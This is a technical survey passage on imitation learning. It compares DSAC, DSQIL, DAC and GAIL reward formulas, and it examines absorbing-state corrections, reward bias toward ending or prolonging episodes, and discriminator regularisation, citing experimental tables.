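(V(s) − γV(s′))/α + λ(r̂ − R − 1/(2αλ))²

along with terms that do not affect the critic, because R comes from the discriminator. The second part is a squared soft Bellman error with a reward of R + 1/(2αλ). The agent's own transitions carry no cloning loss, so their reward is just R. This leads to DSAC's loss:

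δ²(D_demo, R + 1/(2αλ)) + δ²(D_agent, R)

D_demo and D_agent are again the demonstration and agent buffers. DSAC replaces SQIL's rewards of 1 for demonstration pairs and 0 for agent pairs with R plus a bonus and R, respectively. The bonus can be large. For α = 0.2 and λ = 1, it is 2.5, slightly more than R for a pair with D = 0.9.

One part of the derivation remains, the difference V(s) − γV(s′) at each demonstrated step. Reddy and colleagues set γ to 1 so that these differences would telescope. Nishio and colleagues replace the difference with an entropy term, where entropy measures how random the policy is. In soft Q-learning, a state's value equals the average Q-value of the actions plus α times the entropy of the policy. If the Bellman equation holds for the reward R, it follows that

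V(s) − γV(s′) = R + α · entropy

as an average over actions that the agent itself would choose. R does not depend on the critic, so only the entropy would matter for training.

But the differences in the loss come from demonstrations, and there the expert chose the actions. For a single action a, the soft value satisfies V(s) = Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s). The difference at a demonstrated step is therefore

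V(s) − γV(s′) = R − α ln π(a_E|s)

where a_E is the expert's action. The last term is not an entropy. It is α times the cloning loss, and it equals α times the entropy on average only if the agent already chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert.

Suppose the agent has two actions and gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.1. Then −ln π(a_E|s) is 2.30, while the entropy is only 0.33. Reducing the first makes the expert's action more likely, but reducing the entropy makes the policy more certain of the action it already prefers, here the wrong one. The derivation is a reasonable way to arrive at DSAC's loss, but it does not show that DSAC is a form of regularised cloning, especially early in training, when the agent and the expert behave differently.

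DSAC becomes SQIL if R is 0 everywhere and the bonus is 1, and it uses the reward from Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) if the bonus is 0. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) combined this reward with a buffer of old experience and cut the amount of practice GAIL needs by a factor of about ten on average.

Even without the bonus, DSAC differs slightly from DAC in how it trains the critic. In DAC, Kostrikov and colleagues use the demonstrations only to train the discriminator, and the critic learns only from the agent's transitions. DSAC's critic also trains on the demonstrations, as SQIL's does.

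It is unclear how much this replay helps once the reward is learned. Orsini and colleagues varied the ratio of agent data to expert data and found only very small gains from replaying demonstrations. When replay did help, the best ratio was usually 16 to 64 agent transitions for each expert transition, whereas SQIL uses equal numbers of each. On a simulated humanoid, replaying just one expert transition for every 256 agent transitions significantly hurt performance. They suspect that replay mostly helps when rewards are sparse, and that a discriminator may overfit to the demonstrations and score them too highly. DSAC's bonus would raise those scores further. However, Orsini and colleagues did not test starts far from the demonstrations, where high-value demonstrated states might matter more.

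### Experiments with four demonstrations

Nishio and colleagues tested DSAC on four tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with only four demonstrations per task. They trained every method for one million steps with each of ten random seeds. They ran the methods with and without an absorbing-state wrapper, which lets the agent learn a value for the end of an episode instead of assuming that value is zero.

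DSAC performed better overall than the earlier methods, but it needed the wrapper. Without it, performance collapsed on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker2D, a two-legged one. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a likely cause. Early in training, the discriminator easily separates the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so R is negative at almost every step. The agent can then get a higher total reward by falling over, which ends the episode. If D is 0.01 throughout and γ = 0.99, staying upright for 1,000 steps gives a total discounted reward of about −460, while falling after ten steps gives about −44.

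On the simpler tasks, DSAC learned more slowly than SQIL. DSAC's discriminator has to be trained before its scores are useful, while SQIL's rewards are right from the first step. But SQIL's performance peaked early and then declined, which fits the instability that other researchers later reported on similar robots. The decline may have happened because SQIL's effective reward faded, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

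Nishio and colleagues motivated DSAC with agents that start far from the demonstrations, but none of these experiments changed the starting state. An agent trained on four demonstrations often strays from them, so the results are some evidence that a learned reward helps it recover from small errors. They are not evidence about starts far from the demonstrations, where constant rewards were supposed to fail. Reddy and colleagues had already run SQIL from unfamiliar starts in Car Racing and Lunar Lander, and adding DSAC to those tests would have been a natural first step. Nishio and colleagues also left the effect of the bonus to future work, so it is not known whether the part of the reward that comes from the derivation helps.

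Orsini and colleagues tested the reward itself much more broadly, again from ordinary starts. With absorbing states switched on, ln D − ln(1 − D) did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained program. With human demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, GAIL's −ln(1 − D) did better. The agent could not match the human exactly in those tasks, partly because the human recordings varied in length while the agent's episodes were always 200 steps long. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward did better because the divergence behind it has an upper limit, which also limits the penalty for states the agent cannot avoid. If they are right, this is also a reason to doubt DSAC's reward at a distant start, where an exact match is impossible too.

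### A reward that vanishes when imitation succeeds

When the agent behaves exactly like the expert, no classifier can separate their data. As *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes, an optimal discriminator then returns 0.5 for both, and R is 0. Nishio and colleagues saw this trend in their experiments, where the reward for demonstrations was large at first and gradually approached zero. They suggest using this reward as a measure of progress.

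A reward near zero can mean that the agent has succeeded or that the discriminator has failed. A discriminator that has learned nothing, or that has too little capacity to detect the differences that matter, also returns 0.5 for everything.

When R is zero, only the bonus rewards the agent for staying close to the expert. If a state-action pair is equally common in both buffers, the critic is trained with a reward of R + 1/(2αλ) half the time and R the other half. The average is half the bonus, or 1.25 for α = 0.2 and λ = 1. DAC has no bonus, so its reward doesn't favour the expert's behaviour until the agent drifts far enough for the discriminator to tell the two apart.

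The critic also has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Suppose D for some part of the corridor rises from 0.01 to 0.3 as the agent improves and the discriminator retrains. R there rises from −4.6 to −0.8. If the reward rises by the same 3.8 in every state the agent will pass through, the correct values rise by up to 380 with γ = 0.99. The critic can need hundreds of passes to learn the new values, and the discriminator keeps retraining in the meantime. SQIL's stopping rule is less reliable here because the Bellman error can grow again whenever the reward changes.

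The effect of a changing reward depends on the agent's distance from the demonstrations. Near them, the expert's data tend to correct the discriminator's errors. At cell 500, the only training data are the agent's own transitions, all labelled 0, and each round of training lowers the discriminator's scores there for the cells the agent has just visited. The agent may then be drawn to less-visited neighbouring cells in either direction. This encourages exploration, but it can erase the reward slope that was leading the agent to the expert.

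### The successor: Discriminator Soft Q Imitation Learning

Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024), in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, proposed a gentler mixture of SQIL and a discriminator, which they call DSQIL. Two of them, Kuyoshi and Yamane, had also worked on DSAC. DSQIL's rewards are

- D(s, a)/2 + 1/2 for a transition in the demonstrations
- D(s, a)/2 for one of the agent's own

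Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Early in training, when the discriminator easily separates demonstration data from agent data, the rewards are close to SQIL's 1 for demonstrations and 0 for agent transitions. Later, an agent transition with D = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.25.

Furuyama and colleagues now object to constant rewards because a skilled agent still gets 0 for good transitions, which may act as noise in training, rather than because of distant starts. They also revisit Reddy and colleagues' derivation, which sets γ to 1 and leaves a penalty on V(s₀) that their algorithm drops. Their experiments use γ = 0.99.

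With a perfect discriminator, DSQIL halves this noise without changing the average reward. With equal weights, the formula for SQIL's effective reward gives a pair an average of ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A), which is also the output D* of a perfect discriminator. Under DSQIL, the same pair earns D*/2 every time, plus 1/2 when it comes from the expert, which happens in a fraction D* of cases. The average is D*/2 + D*/2 = D*, as in SQIL, but the gap between the rewards for the expert's and the agent's copies of a transition shrinks from 1 to 1/2. Any further advantage must come from how an imperfect discriminator scores pairs that are rare or missing in the buffers.

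Furuyama and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, another physics simulator. The demonstrations came from a policy they had trained with SAC. Each agent practised for 500 episodes, and the table gives the average and spread of its scores over 50 test episodes.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | SQIL | DSQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2,767 ± 386 | 3,002 ± 422 | 2,887 ± 741 |
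| Hopper | 4 | 3,011 ± 460 | 3,114 ± 366 | 3,202 ± 187 |
| Hopper | 8 | 3,052 ± 295 | 3,157 ± 352 | 3,263 ± 3 |
| Hopper | 16 | 3,165 ± 270 | 3,275 ± 6 | 3,210 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 32 | 3,241 ± 141 | 3,288 ± 2 | 3,273 ± 2 |
| Walker2D | 2 | 797 ± 75 | 2,112 ± 689 | 3,521 ± 551 |
| Walker2D | 4 | 2,001 ± 1,360 | 3,799 ± 215 | 3,987 ± 64 |
| Walker2D | 8 | 2,110 ± 1,398 | 3,990 ± 25 | 3,930 ± 16 |
| Walker2D | 16 | 3,572 ± 589 | 3,912 ± 18 | 3,907 ± 19 |
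| Walker2D | 32 | 3,757 ± 236 | 3,906 ± 11 | 3,922 ± 42 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 382 ± 334 | 114 ± 104 | 99 ± 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 599 ± 307 | 144 ± 115 | 1,608 ± 683 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 2,622 ± 342 | 1,874 ± 2,151 | 4,515 ± 290 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 3,228 ± 671 | 4,361 ± 87 | 4,499 ± 105 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 3,351 ± 491 | 4,637 ± 162 | 4,714 ± 69 |

DSQIL's clearest gains over SQIL are on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with four or eight demonstrations, and on Walker2D with two. With 16 or more demonstrations, the two methods score similarly on every task. On Hopper, SQIL scores higher with 2, 16 and 32 demonstrations. DSQIL also does slightly worse than SQIL on HalfCheetah with two demonstrations, although Furuyama and colleagues write that it beats SQIL there regardless of the amount of data. Both methods fall well below behavioral cloning in that case, so a discriminator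 apparently cannot make up for having almost no data.

With 32 demonstrations, SQIL also learned faster on Hopper and Walker2D, while DSQIL learned faster on HalfCheetah. Furuyama and colleagues attribute DSQIL's slow start to the discriminator, which may give unjustified rewards early in training. DSAC had the same weakness on simple tasks.

DSQIL's reward also drifts during training. On HalfCheetah, the reward for the agent's data rose while the reward for the demonstrations fell. The two can never cross, because the reward is always at least 0.5 for a demonstration and at most 0.5 for an agent transition. Furuyama and colleagues saw no harm from the drift but warn that longer training might reduce accuracy.

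DSQIL loses DSAC's advantage for distant starts because its reward depends on D rather than on the log-odds. Raising D from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward by only 0.0045. With the same discriminator that gave DSAC odds of 7 to 1 at cell 500, DSQIL's odds are about 1.03 to 1, barely better than SQIL's. Furuyama and colleagues did not test unfamiliar starts either.

No independent group seems to have repeated the DSAC or DSQIL experiments. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) also pairs SAC with a discriminator, to teach robots to walk, but it is not a replication because it adds the adversarial objective to the actor's loss and does not use DSAC's bonus on demonstrations.

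*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct later evidence on the shape of the reward. It compares formulas for turning a discriminator's output into a reward, keeping everything else the same. The log-odds reward did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with episodes of fixed length, but poorly on small arcade games in which an episode can end early. Chirra and colleagues think the log-odds reward's mostly negative values encouraged agents to end their episodes, as on Hopper and Walker2D.

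They then had a language model propose and refine 200 candidate formulas. The best was an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, steeper than D. D alone, which is DSQIL's reward apart from the scale and the constant, did worst of three S-shaped curves tested on one of the games. Chirra and colleagues explain that the winning curve is almost flat at zero for pairs with log-odds below about −1.8, or D below about 0.14, and so filters out behaviour close to random. That helps an agent that starts where the expert did and sometimes behaves well. But an agent at cell 500, where the log-odds in the example were −5, would be back on a reward plateau.

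## How the sign of a learned reward affects when an agent ends an episode

DSAC's trouble on Hopper and Walker2D comes from how reinforcement learning programs usually handle the end of an episode. When an episode ends, there is no next state, so the program drops γV(s′) from the Bellman equation and trains Q(s, a) towards r(s, a) alone. This is equivalent to sending the agent to an absorbing state where it gets a reward of 0 forever.

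A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose its values knowing that the agent receives 0 after the episode ends. A learned reward has no natural zero. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises all values by 1/(1 − γ) without changing the agent's choices. If the episode can end and the reward afterward stays at 0, the same addition makes the agent more reluctant to end it. The agent's preference then depends partly on the formula that turns D into a reward, regardless of what the expert did. Kostrikov and colleagues call this problem reward bias. An agent with a survival bias prolongs the episode to collect more reward, and one with a termination bias ends it early.

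### Quitting from a distant start

GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive. A discriminator can also provide the reward ln D, which is always negative. The log-odds reward is the sum of these two and can take either sign.

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts 100 cells from the demonstrated region and has a third action that ends the episode immediately, as a walking robot can do by falling over. D is 0.12 everywhere outside the region, so the log-odds reward there is −2. Inside the region, D is 0.5 and the agent can copy the expert forever. The table gives the total discounted reward of three plans for γ = 0.99, without the entropy bonus.

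| Reward | Quit at once | Return and imitate | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.13 | 33 | 13 |
| ln D | −2.1 | −160 | −213 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2 | −127 | −200 |

With either of the rewards that are negative far from the demonstrations, ending the episode is by far the best plan. It also looks good long before the agent learns the value of returning to the demonstrated region, because an agent that has never reached that region compares −2 for ending the episode with about −200 for continuing.

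A higher reward inside the region helps only if the agent starts close to it. If each step there earned +1, returning would earn more than ending the episode only from within 41 cells. The bias toward ending the episode is therefore worst when the agent starts far away.

Suppose that the absorbing state also earns −2 per step. Quitting then totals −200, the same as wandering forever, and returning is the best plan at −127. Scoring the absorbing state like its surroundings makes returning the best plan for all three rewards. However, D is still constant outside the region, so the agent remains on a reward plateau with no signal for which way to go. From 500 cells away, returning beats quitting by only 1.3.

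### Loitering instead of finishing

A positive reward causes the opposite problem when the expert's episodes end in success. Suppose the final step of a task has D = 0.9 and earns 2.3 under GAIL's reward. An agent that stays in states with D = 0.1 earns only 0.105 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99 this adds up to 10.5 over an endless run, so the agent does better by never finishing the task.

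Training the discriminator further does not necessarily help. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, because that step makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps. It gives D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D = 0 for the step back. With the reward −ln(1 − D) and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more for any γ above about 0.73.

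If success is the only way to end an episode, a designer can make every reward negative. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) does this for robot manipulation by subtracting the largest possible reward from every step, which stops agents from delaying the end of the task. In the corridor, the agent can also end the episode by failing, so the same shift would encourage it to fail early.

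### A learned score for the absorbing state

DAC is meant to work without any such knowledge of the task. It lets the discriminator decide how good or bad it is for an episode to end:

1. When an episode reaches a genuine ending, DAC redirects its last transition to an absorbing state and adds a transition from that state to itself. It does this for both the expert's recordings and the agent's episodes.
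2. It adds one more number to the description of every state, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. The rest of the absorbing state's description is zeros.
3. The discriminator trains on these extra transitions along with the ordinary ones, so it learns a score for the absorbing state.
4. The critic trains on them too. The last action of an episode is then worth r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …, where s_a is the absorbing state.

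The infinite sum equals γr(s_a)/(1 − γ), so a program could calculate it directly. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable. One likely reason is that r(s_a) keeps changing as the discriminator trains. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in r(s_a) immediately changes the calculated value by about 10, whereas a critic that learns from repeated transitions adjusts gradually.

Their experiments show that the sign of the reward alone can raise an agent's score. On Hopper, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, so GAIL's reward was 0.69 at every step. Without using any demonstrations, the agent learned only to stay upright, but it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning.

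Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

Whether DAC protects an agent that starts far from the demonstrations depends on how the demonstrations end. A walking expert does not fall, so the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data and gets a low score, which makes the penalty for quitting large. But if the expert's episodes end in success, the absorbing state also appears in the expert's data. If it is equally common in both, D there is 0.5 and the log-odds reward is 0. The penalty for quitting in the corridor is then 2 again, as it was without the correction.

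Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, similarly object that DAC can confuse success with failure because it sends every finished episode to the same absorbing state. They propose using the log-odds reward without an absorbing state, and they tested this on five small grid worlds. In the first two, an episode could end only when the agent reached the goal. In the others, it could also end when the agent opened the wrong door, opened two doors in the wrong order or touched lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

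| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ln D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents trained with GAIL's reward almost never succeeded, even with 1,000 demonstrations. Agents given only a constant penalty solved the empty room without any demonstrations. DAC did worst where the agent had several ways to end an episode, as one would expect if the objection is right. However, Jena and colleagues built their own version of DAC, which learned only from fresh experience and was slow to learn even in the simpler worlds. Some of the gap may therefore come from their version rather than the shared absorbing state.

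The argument for the log-odds reward assumes a perfect discriminator that gives +R for each expert action and −R for any other. An agent on the expert's path gains nothing by looping, because each detour loses as much reward as a correct step gains, and it gains nothing by quitting early. The argument fails when the agent starts far from the path. If the agent is d steps from an expert path of p steps, returning and following the path gives a total reward of (p − d)R without discounting, while quitting gives −R. Quitting therefore gives more reward when d is greater than p + 1. The demonstrations in these tests were about ten steps long, so an agent starting 12 steps away would get more reward by quitting.

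This also helps explain why the log-odds reward did so well here without an absorbing state, even though it made DSAC's walking robots collapse. A preference for short episodes does little harm in the grid worlds, where the expert finishes quickly, but a short episode is a failure for a walking robot.

### When the bias happens to suit the task

Reward bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. Reddy and colleagues also compared SQIL with the original GAIL, without the correction. GAIL beat SQIL on the Atari game Breakout and did about as well on Space Invaders. GAIL's reward in these games was −ln(1 − D), which encourages survival. The player has five lives in Breakout and three in Space Invaders, and the program treated each lost life as the end of an episode, so the agent had many chances to learn to avoid endings. SQIL did better on Pong, where episodes end less often.

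The original GAIL also beat SQIL on Lunar Lander when the agent started somewhere the expert never visited, with 98% success. Its reward there was ln D, which encourages the agent to end the episode, and landing ends it. The corrected version did far worse from that start, but the two versions were almost level from the usual one, at 95% and 93%. The bias therefore mattered far more when the agent started outside the demonstrations. A crash also ends the episode, so the discriminator must still have helped the agent land safely. But without the corrected version for comparison, the 98% would have looked like evidence that GAIL's learned reward works well from unfamiliar starts.

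SQIL treats an ended episode as worth 0. This is harmless on the reward plateau, because wandering there is also worth 0 until value propagates from the demonstrations. In the demonstrated region, SQIL's rewards are positive, which should encourage the agent to keep the episode going. But Reddy and colleagues found that SQIL worked both in tasks where ending is a failure and in tasks where it is a success, and concluded that SQIL is not sensitive to the reward for ending.

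Different implementations of the same method can even have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a small test in which an agent can move between two states for ten steps or leave early for a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other, so the expert stays in the first version and leaves early in the second. Two of three public GAIL implementations matched the expert when it stayed and did worse than random when it left. The third did the reverse. A published GAIL score on tasks where episodes vary in length may depend on which implementation the researchers chose.

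Orsini and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger study. In five of their ten tasks, episodes could end early and longer ones usually meant better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of it came from the bias rather than from imitation.

Ending an episode can also act as a penalty, even when the designer sets none. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studied a policy that an expert could interrupt with an emergency stop. When each stop ended the episode, the policy learned to avoid interruptions above all else and its success rate collapsed, although the stops carried no reward or penalty. The fix was to end the episode but keep the next state's value in the Bellman equation. This works when the task could have continued,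 as it could when an episode runs out of time, but it doesn't apply when a robot has really fallen.

### Endings in methods with implicit rewards

Some newer methods learn Q directly and use the reward it implies, as regularised cloning does, instead of training a separate reward function. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that these methods can have the same bias. IQ-Learn, the best-known of them at the time, also gives absorbing states a value of 0. In a simple test, a point had to reach a goal without entering a surrounding area that ended the episode. IQ-Learn did not penalise this area enough and often failed to reach the goal.

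LS-IQ calculates the value of the absorbing state directly, as r/(1 − γ). This calculation was unstable in DAC, but LS-IQ can use it because its two rewards never change.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated humanoid, using the same rewards as in the corridor, +2 for the expert and −2 for the agent. With the correction, the average value of actions that ended an episode settled at −200, and the agent learned to walk. Without it, that average stayed between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, the estimated value of continuing had become about as low as that of ending the episode, or lower. *RAPID* (2025), a system that steers drones at high speed from camera images, adopted LS-IQ's treatment of absorbing states.

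When the agent starts far from the demonstrations, LS-IQ's correction gives ending the episode and wandering forever the same value, −200. Unlike DAC's correction, it does not weaken when the expert's episodes end in success, because each of the agent's own endings keeps its reward of −2. However, the agent's successful endings get the same low target, and only the matching transitions in the expert's data offset it.

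### A formula found by search

All of these corrections change the value of the ending without changing the reward formula. Chirra and colleagues instead used their language-model search to change the formula. They started from four existing formulas, including GAIL's and the log-odds reward. In each round, GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and combined them into new ones. The researchers trained an agent with each candidate on a small version of Space Invaders, measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's, and kept the best candidates. The search took three hours.

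The winner, which they call Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), is

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

where x is the log-odds and sigmoid(x) is D itself. In terms of D, this equals D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). The reward is 0.89 for D = 0.9, 0.25 for D = 0.5 and only 0.001 for D = 0.1.

On the game used for the search, DAIL brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and raised the agent's normalised score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other small games. On simulated robots, DAIL had the best average, although the log-odds reward had a slightly higher median. A second search produced formulas with a very similar shape.

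DAIL outscored GAIL under three of the five settings the researchers tried. On the three games combined, with the expert's score set to 1, DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL 0.32 when the researchers limited the discriminator with spectral normalisation. With no such limits, GAIL scored 0.85 and DAIL 0.80.

DAIL's reward is always positive, like GAIL's, so a difference in sign cannot explain its gains over GAIL. However, it gives the agent less incentive to loiter in poor states. In the earlier example, loitering at D = 0.1 forever would earn 0.12 under DAIL, less than the 0.89 for finishing. But loitering at D = 0.5 would earn 25, so an agent that can wait in a fairly expert-like state still has an incentive not to finish. The experiments could not have revealed this problem, because the robot episodes had a fixed length and survival is part of playing the games well.

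## Why learned rewards can also go flat, and energy rewards as a remedy

A learned reward can guide an agent from a distant start only if the discriminator gives different scores to different distant states, but a perfect discriminator gives them all the same score.

Suppose a state-action pair makes up a share ρ_E of the expert's data and ρ_A of the agent's. In a training mixture with equal amounts of both, the pair adds

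−ρ_E ln D − ρ_A ln(1 − D)

to the discriminator's loss. This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which requires ρ_E/D = ρ_A/(1 − D). Solving for D gives the best possible score:

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A)

A pair that makes up 1% of the expert's data and 3% of the agent's gets D* = 0.25. If the expert never produced the pair, D* is 0, no matter how often the agent produced it.

In the corridor, D* is therefore 0 in every cell the agent has visited outside the demonstrated region. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0 in all of them. The log-odds reward would be minus infinity, but a program has to keep D slightly above 0. If the limit is 10⁻⁸, all these cells earn −18.4, so this reward is also flat, at a lower level than SQIL's 0. In cells that neither the expert nor the agent has visited, the formula for D* gives 0/0, so any value of D is equally good there.

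GAIL's discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that if a gap separates the real data from the generated data, some smooth discriminator classifies both perfectly and is completely flat on both. Their construction puts the change from 1 to 0 in the middle third of the gap. If the agent's data cover cells 300 to 500, such a discriminator returns 1 up to cell 100 and 0 from cell 200 onwards. It has a slope only between these cells, where the agent never goes. Arjovsky and Bottou proved a similar result for data that lie on thin surfaces in a space with many dimensions, even if the surfaces cross.

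These theorems show that a flat, perfect discriminator exists, but training might not produce it. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze an image generator and trained a new discriminator against it, accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training steps. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a simulated walking humanoid, using Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that scores movements from one state to the next and does not need the expert's actions. With the policy frozen, a retrained discriminator perfectly separated the policy's movements from the expert's within 75 training steps, and its scores for the policy's movements fell to zero.

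Diwan and colleagues argue that the discriminator also becomes perfect early in ordinary training, because the policy's movements hardly overlap with the expert's. In another test, they added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's data and recorded an AMP discriminator's scores for the noisy data at various points in ordinary training. The average score fell with distance from the real data, as it should to guide an agent back. But scores at any given distance varied widely relative to the average, so neighbouring states could easily rank in the wrong order.

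A discriminator therefore generalises to distant states only because something limits it, such as a small network, a short training run or a constraint on its shape. Several methods try to set this limit deliberately.

### Turning a cliff into a ramp

One way to limit a discriminator D is to penalise steep slopes in its output. Suppose D must fall from 1 at cell 0 to 0 at cell 500, and the penalty is the sum of the squared changes between neighbouring cells. A sudden drop between two cells gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while a steady decline gives 500 × (1/500)² = 0.002. The penalty therefore pushes D towards a steady decline, which has the lowest penalty of any shape because squaring makes one large step count for more than several small steps that cover the same height.

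A reward equal to D would then rise by 0.002 with each step towards the region. With γ = 0.99, the agent's odds of stepping towards it from cell 500 would be about 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.01 to 1 for SQIL.

A flat function would incur no penalty, so the ramp exists only because the classification loss keeps the values at its two ends different. But that loss also pushes D towards 0 in every cell the agent visits, which flattens the ramp where the agent needs it. How far the slope continues into those cells depends on the penalty's strength.

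The standard version, called a gradient penalty, adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · average of (‖∇D‖ − k)²

Here ‖∇D‖ is the steepness of D with respect to its inputs, λ is the weight of the penalty, and k is a target steepness, usually 1. The average is over random points on straight lines between agent samples and demonstrations. The corridor calculation corresponds to k = 0. A target of 1 makes less sense over a long distance, because D can rise by only 1 in total. Across a gap of 10 units, D would have to zigzag to have a steepness of 1 everywhere, and almost half of its slopes would lead away from the expert. A neural network may never learn this shape, but the penalty would not discourage it.

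Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) made the strongest case for this kind of constraint in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*. A function is Lipschitz if its steepness never exceeds some fixed limit. They tested a method similar to DAC, which learns from a buffer of old experience, on simulated robots with ten demonstrations. Without a gradient penalty, the agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the network's weights, helped slightly, and adding random variation to the expert's labels helped more, but the agent still performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, it nearly matched the expert. The difference was large on every robot except the easiest, a double pendulum.

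Their explanation is that an unconstrained discriminator fits the demonstrations too closely, which leaves narrow peaks of reward at the demonstrated pairs. A critic that learns from the Bellman equation reproduces these peaks in its values, and the policy then optimizes towards them. In their tests, the original GAIL, which learns from complete runs of fresh experience, still reached its best performance without the penalty, although the penalty helped on the humanoid, the hardest task.

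Blondé and colleagues also derive a limit on how steep the values can be when the reward is Lipschitz. Their limit is δ/√(1 − γ²C), where δ is the reward's greatest steepness and C measures how strongly the environment and the policy magnify small differences. This limit is too low. Suppose that each step multiplies the state by 0.9 whatever the agent does, the reward equals the state, and γ = 0.99. The value then has a slope of 1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + … ≈ 9.2, but the formula gives a limit of only 2.2. The error comes from adding the squares of slopes that can reinforce one another. A larger limit does hold, so values still cannot become arbitrarily steep if discounting outweighs the growth of small differences. But an upper limit on steepness does not rule out plateaus.

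The reward formula also affects how steep the reward is. If the steepness of D is at most k, that of −ln(1 − D) is at most k/(1 − D), which stays near k while D is small. The limit for ln D is k/D, which grows without bound as D approaches 0. Blondé and colleagues consider this a drawback of rewards that contain ln D, and in their tests −ln(1 − D) did much better than the log-odds reward. When the agent starts far from the demonstrations, though, the steepness of ln D makes small differences in D noticeable, but it magnifies the discriminator's errors just as much.

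In a large study, Orsini and colleagues dispute that the gradient penalty is necessary. They compared seven ways of limiting the discriminator against no explicit limit. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty came slightly behind, level with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep ordinary classifiers from overfitting. Agents did very well with no explicit limit on four of the robots that Blondé and colleagues had also used. Limits mattered more on the humanoid, on tasks with a simulated hand, and with human demonstrations.

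Orsini and colleagues suggest that Blondé and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they tested only one configuration of the other settings. Without an explicit limit, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of one millionth, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the agent, so slow training apparently acted as a limit. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. The two groups disagree less than it first appears. The discriminator must not become too good too quickly, and a gradient penalty is only one way to prevent that.

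Neither group moved the agent's starting state, so their results concern learning near the demonstrations. A penalty may also fail to affect distant states if the designer applies it in the wrong place. DRAGAN, a variant that Blondé and colleagues describe, smooths the discriminator only at noisy copies of the demonstrations, so it would not create a reward slope to guide an agent much further away than the noise extends.

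### Oscillation and C-GAIL

Even a smooth reward changes whenever the discriminator retrains on the agent's latest behaviour, so the agent's performance can rise and fall repeatedly.

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process with control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable. It models GAIL's training with differential equations and shows that training cannot settle at the ideal outcome, where the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere. At that point the imitation reward is the same for every action, but GAIL also rewards the policy for randomness, so the agent can increase its reward only by acting more randomly. The agent therefore drifts away from the expert, even with unlimited data and perfect networks. Removing the randomness term would fix this, but the agent would then explore less and be more likely to overfit.

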